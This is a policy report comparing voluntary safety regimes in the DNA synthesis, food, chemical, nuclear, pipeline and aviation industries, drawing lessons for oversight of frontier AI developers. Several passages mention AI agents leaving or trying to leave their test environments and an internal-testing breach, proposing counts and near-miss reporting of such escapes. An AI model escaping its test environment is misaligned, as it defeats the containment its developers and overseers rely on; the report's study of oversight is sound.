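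The Center for Health Security's *CHS Commends Senators' New Bill to Create Federal Biotech Security Framework* (2026) says that many leading American DNA suppliers already meet the bill's standards. A law would therefore cost them little, and it would impose the same costs on competitors that don't screen. This helps explain why the industry supports mandatory screening. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, lists that support among the reasons for the policy's political momentum. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also called for mandatory screening in an open letter in June. They too have an interest in it, because screening DNA orders puts most of the burden on others rather than on AI developers.

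Hopkins suggests that American rules may lead suppliers abroad to adopt screening, without any treaty, to keep their access to the American market. But this wouldn't affect suppliers with no American customers. Britain, which has had only voluntary guidance since 2024, was considering a screening law in August 2026. The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* notes that the law would have limited effect without similar rules in other countries that make DNA.

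### What separated high participation from low

| Scheme | Who took part | What put pressure on companies | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetically modified plants | Nearly all developers, according to FDA | Food-additive law, other agencies' permits, grain buyers | Still voluntary |
| GRAS food ingredients | Notices for about 40% of ingredients (range 30–57%) | Food-additive law, some large customers | Compulsory notices proposed in 2026 |
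| Nanomaterials | Reports on 28 of 91 chemicals probably on sale | A distant prospect of regulation | Compulsory reporting from 2017 |
| Recombinant DNA | Compulsory for institutions with NIH grants; share of other companies unknown | Grants, local laws, bills in Congress | Product laws applied to companies from 1986 |
| Made-to-order DNA | Suppliers with about 80% of capacity, by the industry's estimate | Reputation, government guidance | Compulsory for federally funded buyers from 2026 |

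FDA's two schemes make the most useful comparison because the same agency ran both under the same law. Under either scheme, a company that wrongly decided its new protein or sweetener needed no approval was selling an illegal additive. The legal penalty therefore can't explain why nearly all crop developers volunteered for review while many ingredient makers did not.

The chance of being noticed for skipping review probably explains much of the difference between crops and food ingredients. FDA dealt with about eight new crops a year, and other agencies usually knew about them, whereas a new ingredient might be one line on the label of a product from any of thousands of manufacturers. Buyers probably mattered too. Grain companies wanted to be able to point to a federal review because modified crops were controversial, while few shoppers have ever asked whether FDA has seen the evidence on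 an ingredient such as an emulsifier.

The nanomaterials programme had neither of these advantages. EPA had no full list of the companies involved, and most customers didn't ask whether a supplier had reported. The threat of a law was too remote to make reporting worthwhile under Segerson and Miceli's condition, and companies that reported gave EPA information it could use to regulate them. A promise not to penalise participants for what they disclosed might have helped, but it would have weakened the rules on new chemicals.

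Making federal funding conditional on following guidelines worked well with organisations that needed the money. A single NIH grant could bring a whole university under NIH's guidelines, and the new DNA policy relies on the same method. Neither NIH nor the new policy could bind a company that relied on private investment.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Frontier AI developers have more in common with crop developers than with ingredient makers. There are few of them, they publicize their products heavily, and some of their customers care about safety, so it isn't surprising that five of the leading American companies signed testing agreements. But buyers could put pressure on crop developers partly because FDA publishes its list of completed consultations, and buyers of AI models have no such list.

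FDA also had a legal standard to apply, which was reasonable certainty of no harm. A "no questions" letter meant that its scientists had found no reason to doubt that a food met that standard. The main risk for a crop developer that skipped a consultation was a later finding that its food had been illegal all along. An AI developer that skips the review doesn't face that risk, because no American law sets a level of safety that a model has to reach before release.

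Food reviews also cover a particular use. A company tells FDA how much of an ingredient it will add to a food such as breakfast cereal, and the evidence has to show that this use is safe. A general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses. Unlike the soybean that FDA discussed with Calyxt, it may also be altered by its developer a month after the review.

A slow review also does much more commercial harm to an AI developer than to a crop developer. A consultation of several months adds little to the years it takes to develop a crop, but a frontier model usually keeps its lead for only a few weeks.

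The effect of incomplete participation also varies by product. If companies notify FDA of 40% of their ingredients, people who eat the other 60% run the extra risk, and each further notice reduces it a little. If participating suppliers hold 80% of the market for made-to-order DNA, they may stop a careless customer but only delay a determined one, who can go to another supplier. People who want to misuse AI can also switch models, so participation as high as in the plant scheme would give less protection against them.

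Accidents during AI development resemble the recombinant DNA case more closely than they do FDA's food consultations. NIH's guidelines applied to laboratory research, before there was a product to sell, whereas FDA's consultations concern food that is about to reach the market. Rules for internal tests of AI models, such as the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach, could borrow much from the 1976 guidelines, including the local committees and the containment levels that rise with the risk. The rules would need a different means of enforcement, because frontier developers get most of their money from customers and investors and have few federal grants to lose.

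## Past voluntary regimes for running hazardous industries

The September accord and several bills in Congress would have auditors check, year after year, how an AI developer runs its business. Chemical plants, nuclear power stations, pipelines and airlines have needed this kind of check for decades, and in all four industries at least part of it was voluntary.

### Responsible Care

In December 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. It hurt the whole chemical industry's reputation, because most Americans didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. Canadian companies launched a safety programme called Responsible Care in 1985. The main US trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted it in the late 1980s and made it a condition of membership. Such a condition could drive companies away, since a company can benefit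 from much of an association's lobbying without joining. Jennifer Nash, who has studied such programmes, finds that trade associations have imposed them only in industries the public distrusts.

King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* describes the six codes of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program, which contained more than 100 management practices on subjects such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning. The codes required companies to adopt these practices but set no targets for results. For example, one required an "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying an amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The industry association could expel a company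 that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when the study came out in 2000.

King and Lenox tested whether Responsible Care members cut their pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used emissions that 3,606 plants reported to EPA between 1987 and 1996. The plants belonged to about 1,500 companies, of which 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Because a pound of phosgene, a chemical weapon, is more dangerous than a pound of food colouring, King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by the size of spill that requires an emergency response. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol.

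Large plants emit more than small ones, and some products are dirtier to make than others. For each branch of the industry in each year, King and Lenox therefore estimated what a plant of a given size would normally emit, and subtracted this from what it did emit:

relative emissions = E − (a + b₁s + b₂s²)

Here E is the plant's weighted emissions, s is its size (based on its number of employees), and a, b₁ and b₂ are numbers fitted to that branch and year. A positive result means the plant is dirtier than normal for its type and size. King and Lenox put these results on a common scale, averaged them across each company's plants and measured how they changed from year to year.

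Companies with high relative emissions were more likely to be members in 1990, as were large and well-known companies. Members then improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox looked only at changes within each company, the difference was no longer statistically significant, but this test relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about saying that membership slowed improvement, and more confident that it didn't speed it up.

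Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade, so a member could truthfully report large reductions and credit the programme. But non-members began to improve faster after 1990, while members continued at about their old pace. This may be because campaigners and regulators concentrated on companies outside the programme. Membership could also protect a dirty company by making it look like the clean ones. After an accident, the company could say that it had followed accepted practice, and outsiders could not easily check how well it had done so.

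### More pollution, fewer accidents

King and Lenox's comparison could be misleading if the companies that joined were those that would have found it hardest to cut pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Their method relies on the fact that a company joins as a whole, while its plants face different local pressures. Their earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. If local politics force Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care costs the company less. That pressure shouldn't directly affect Dow's plant in Louisiana, so any change in the Louisiana plant's pollution linked to the New Jersey pressure is more likely to come from membership.

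By this method, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so membership offset nearly four years of that decline. The size of the effect is uncertain. In the earlier draft, membership had no significant effect on average, and only some versions of the calculation showed a rise in air pollution relative to plant size, of 7–9%. The method also assumes that what a company such as Dow learns at its plants in one state doesn't affect its plants in another, though sharing good practice was one of the programme's purposes. But neither version of the paper found that members cut their pollution more than non-members.

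Membership seems to have done more to prevent accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that it prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. Matching members with similar non-members gives a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The first method also gives a reduction of 5.75 for accidents involving process safety or breaches of the codes, which is odd because the total should already include these accidents. The true effect could therefore be far from 69%, but even the smaller estimate implies savings of $180 million a year.

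Self-interest may explain the difference between pollution and accidents. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and stops production, while routine emissions are usually legal and mostly harm the neighbours. A company that learns at an industry meeting how to prevent explosions therefore has good reason to use the advice, even if nobody checks. Similarly, AI developers could be quick to learn from each other how to stop agents from damaging the developers' own systems, but slower to spend money on reducing risks that fall mostly on outsiders.

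### What outside certification changed

By October 2002 the industry was changing the programme. Terry Yosie of the American Chemistry Council told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that a "modernized management system" had replaced the old codes and that a new compulsory security programme included third-party verification. According to a federal report that King cites in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, his research contributed directly to the reform. From 2005 members also had to hire accredited auditors to examine their headquarters and some of their plants, and to renew their certification every three years.

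Researchers have not found that certification made a measurable difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with others before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. It found no statistically discernible effect on emissions on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years. Accidents are rare, so the second study could have missed a small improvement. But if certification had greatly improved the programme, these studies should have found some sign of it.

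The likely reason is that auditors certified a company's management system. They checked that the company set goals, assigned responsibility and reviewed its progress, but the programme set no limit on emissions, so a company with modest goals could pass. The auditors whom AI developers hire under the September accord may have the same problem. An auditor could learn more by counting how often a developer's agents left their test environment in the past year and checking whether that number was falling.

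Even a much stricter programme would not have covered most chemical companies, since about nine in ten were not members. *Policing pollution*, an Australian study of Responsible Care, argues that most companies' willingness to comply with the code may ultimately depend on forcing it on the few that refuse. A trade association can't force its code on a company that has never joined.

### Nuclear operators inspect each other

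In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The presidential commission that investigated the accident recommended that the industry set and police its own standards, alongside stricter government ones. That December the companies that ran American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In 2011 the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling described how INPO works and considered whether oil companies should copy it.

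At the time, 26 companies ran 104 reactors at 66 sites. INPO inspected each site every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one inspection. An inspection took five or six weeks, including two on site. The team watched how people worked and how they handled simulated emergencies, and INPO discouraged inspectors from simply ticking boxes. Visiting engineers also took good ideas back to their own plants.

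INPO then graded each plant from 1, the best, to 5. About 40% of plants got a 1, between 40% and 50% got a 2, and 10–15% got a 3 or 4. A 5 meant problems serious enough for a shutdown, and no plant had received one since the late 1980s. INPO kept the grades from the public, but once a year its president met privately with the 26 chief executives and told them every plant's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it to the others at the meeting. At the conference dinner, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1.

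The chief executives had a practical reason to care about each other's plants, because another serious accident could have turned the public against all of them. Rees's 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, which made INPO the standard example of successful self-regulation, takes its title from this. Poor grades also cost companies money, because the industry's mutual insurer could look at them and charged lower premiums to plants that did well. A company that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight elsewhere, and would probably have lost its cover. No company had tried this by 2011.

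INPO also had enough money to do the work. Its 2010 budget was $99 million, roughly $950,000 per reactor, and it matched industry salaries so that it could recruit people who knew as much as those they inspected. CAISI's budget is about a tenth of INPO's 2010 budget.

Plants improved a great deal over these years. INPO's chief executive, Jim Ellis, told the oil spill commission in 2010 that a typical reactor's output had risen from about 63% of its maximum in the 1980s to about 91%. Automatic emergency shutdowns at the average reactor had fallen from about seven a year to none, and workers' routine radiation exposure had fallen to a sixth of its earlier level. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports these figures, which come from INPO and reflect well on it. Higher output also doesn't prove greater safety, although a badly run plant usually struggles to achieve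 high output.

### How much INPO owed to the regulator

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the best evidence that companies can police each other. Its inspectors were competent, nearly every poor performer faced real pressure, and no nuclear operator could opt out. But INPO worked alongside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses nuclear plants and can close them. In later work quoted by King and Lenox, Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

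The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how INPO and the NRC worked together. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems there, including workers asleep on the job. INPO sent more inspectors and sharper letters, but the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, still didn't do enough, and the plant kept running until the NRC ordered it to shut in 1987. An INPO panel harshly criticised the company's plan for restarting it, and several top executives lost their jobs. The oil spill commission says the episode established INPO's reputation in the industry for having "a great deal of clout".

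Even without an order, INPO persuaded some companies in its first 15 years to shut plants or delay starting them until they had fixed particular problems, according to World Nuclear News. But those companies knew that INPO told the NRC about serious problems it couldn't resolve. The NRC also tightened its own rules on training, control rooms and emergency planning after Three Mile Island. No group of American plants operated under INPO but not the NRC, so nobody can measure how much of the improvement each produced.

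Some critics thought that INPO's success made the NRC too relaxed. The campaign group POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) takes its title from an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". The Union of Concerned Scientists has criticised both bodies for not inspecting some plants rigorously enough, and has questioned whether INPO can be impartial when the industry funds it.

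An incident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio supports the critics. In 2001 the NRC wanted the plant and others like it to check for cracks by the end of the year, but it let Davis-Besse run until February 2002. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. INPO and the NRC had missed the damage in years of inspections. The owner later paid $28 million to settle federal charges that it had misled the NRC about the lid's condition.

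The oil spill commission treats self-policing as a supplement to regulation, and gives two examples of self-policing without a strong government presence. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The SEC's chairman ended the programme in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed", after banks such as Bear Stearns misjudged their exposure to falling house prices. Electricity companies followed a voluntary plan for storing toxic coal ash while the EPA held off regulating it. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the ash.

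Like nuclear companies, frontier AI developers are few, and a disaster at one could hurt them all. But nuclear companies mostly served separate regions at regulated prices when they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, so a company could send engineers to help another's plant without losing customers to it. AI developers compete directly with each other. They also have no equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, since the Commerce Department can take a model off the market but has no inspectors at the developers.

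### Pipelines before and after Colonial

American pipeline companies have long had to follow rules on leaks and corrosion, but until 2021 the Transportation Security Administration's (TSA) guidelines on protecting pipelines against attack were voluntary. TSA reviewed companies' security plans, visited important sites and, with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), offered detailed reviews of their computer network designs, but a company could decline any of these.

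The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, found serious weaknesses in TSA's pipeline security program in December 2018, more than two years before the attack that made pipeline security a national issue. TSA's pipeline security branch had 14 staff in 2012 and 2013 but only one in 2014. Of the 100 pipeline systems that TSA considered most critical, at least 34 had told the agency that they had no critical facilities, which left TSA none to visit on those systems. TSA's guidelines didn't clearly define "critical facility", so a company could give that answer honestly.

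On 7 May 2021 criminals encrypted business computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half the fuel used on the US East Coast. They had got in through an old remote-access account that needed only a password. Colonial shut the whole pipeline as a precaution, paid a ransom of about $4.4 million, and restarted five days later. By then drivers in several states had emptied petrol stations.

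TSA had reportedly been trying since 2020 to arrange a review of Colonial's network, and the company had put it off. When members of a House committee questioned the chief executive, Joseph Blount, in June 2021, he said Colonial had delayed the review, not refused it, because of the pandemic and a move to new offices. Those reasons may have been honest, but the review was voluntary, so Colonial faced no deadline and no penalty for the delay. A review might have found the old account.

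TSA responded quickly because it already had the power to issue compulsory security directives, though it had never used that power on pipelines. Its first directive came three weeks after the attack and required operators of critical pipelines to report cyber incidents within 12 hours, appoint a coordinator who could be reached at any time, and compare their defences with TSA's guidelines. A second directive in July required all these operators to have specific protections, a recovery plan and a review of their network's design, of the kind that Colonial had postponed.

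Operators complained that TSA had written the second directive in a hurry and that some of its measures didn't suit the equipment that controls pipelines. A year later TSA replaced many of the detailed instructions with security goals that companies could meet in their own way. In 2023 the Homeland Security Department's inspector general found that TSA still needed to track compliance better. The mandatory rules had stopped companies from postponing reviews, but TSA still had too few people to check the results.

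Legal powers do little to support a voluntary scheme if companies don't expect officials to use them. The Transportation Security Administration had such powers for nearly 20 years, and a company could still put off a review without risking a penalty. Members of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations took the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's powers more seriously because the commission closed plants.

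### Does voluntary reporting win more candour?

Opponents of compulsory AI review say that companies are more honest with testers who can't punish them. Aviation is a good test of this claim because pilots report their own mistakes voluntarily in an industry where almost everything else requires a licence or certificate.

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and only just cleared the same ridge. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the space agency NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976.

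NASA has received more than two million reports, and it removes names and other identifying details before sharing what it learns from them. The FAA doesn't use the reports to punish anyone, except when they concern accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, a pilot who reported it to NASA within ten days will usually escape the penalty, provided that the violation wasn't deliberate and the pilot has no other recent one.

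In 1968 the FAA promised immunity to people who reported near-collisions in the air. Reports rose sharply, then fell after the promise ended. Reporting was voluntary throughout, so the immunity made people more willing to report. Protection also mattered at American Airlines, where pilots could report safety problems to a joint committee of the airline, their union and the FAA. The programme lapsed in 2008 because the airline and the union couldn't agree on how far it should protect pilots from discipline.

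Immunity is also valuable only if there are penalties. A pilot who reports to NASA gets protection from a penalty that the FAA could otherwise impose, and a purely voluntary system would have nothing comparable to offer. Aviation therefore supports the claim that fear of punishment makes people less candid, but not the claim that safety rules have to be voluntary to get honest reports.

Companies may respond differently from pilots, since they have more money at stake. The FAA also lets airlines avoid fines by disclosing their own violations, as long as the violations stop. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed compulsory inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft. It kept flying them for more than a week, with the knowledge of an FAA supervisor, and later found cracks in six. Two FAA inspectors brought the case to Congress, and Southwest eventually paid $7.5 million. The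 protection Southwest gained by disclosing the violation made an overly friendly regulator less likely to act.

Honest reports also achieve little if nobody acts on them. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, found that voluntary reports and FAA data had shown close encounters between airliners and helicopters there since at least 2011. The FAA had these warnings but left the helicopter route open, even though airliners and helicopters came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024.

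The American AI review is voluntary but lacks the protections that made pilots willing to report safety problems. Congress could combine a mandatory review with a separate channel for reporting near misses, such as an agent's failed attempt to leave its test environment. Developers' engineers would report to a body with no enforcement powers, and neither they nor their employers would be penalized for honest mistakes reported promptly. Reporting serious incidents would remain mandatory, as it is for accidents in aviation.

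### The four regimes compared

The results in the table are more certain for Responsible Care than for the other three regimes. Researchers could compare members of Responsible Care with non-members, but had no similar comparison for the others.

| Regime | Sanction | Outside check | Treatment of outsiders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | Expulsion, never used by 2000 | None required at first; accredited auditors from 2005 | No duties under the programme | No reduction in pollution compared with non-members, and perhaps an increase; probably fewer accidents; no measurable gain from certification |
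| INPO | Pressure from other chief executives, higher insurance premiums, closure by the NRC | Teams drawn partly from other companies, plus the insurer and the NRC | No operators outside, since leaving would put their insurance at risk | Large improvements in operation, for which the NRC shares the credit; missed the damage at Davis-Besse |
| Pipeline security | None in practice before 2021; civil penalties since | TSA reviews that companies could postpone; compulsory assessments since | Companies could stay out before 2021; directives now bind all critical operators | Important gaps remained until the Colonial attack; compliance checks were still weak in 2023 |
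| Aviation incident reporting | No penalty for staying silent about most incidents; ordinary penalties for violations | NASA collects reports; the FAA certifies and inspects | Pilots who don't report get no protection from penalties | More than two million reports, but officials didn't always act on the warnings |
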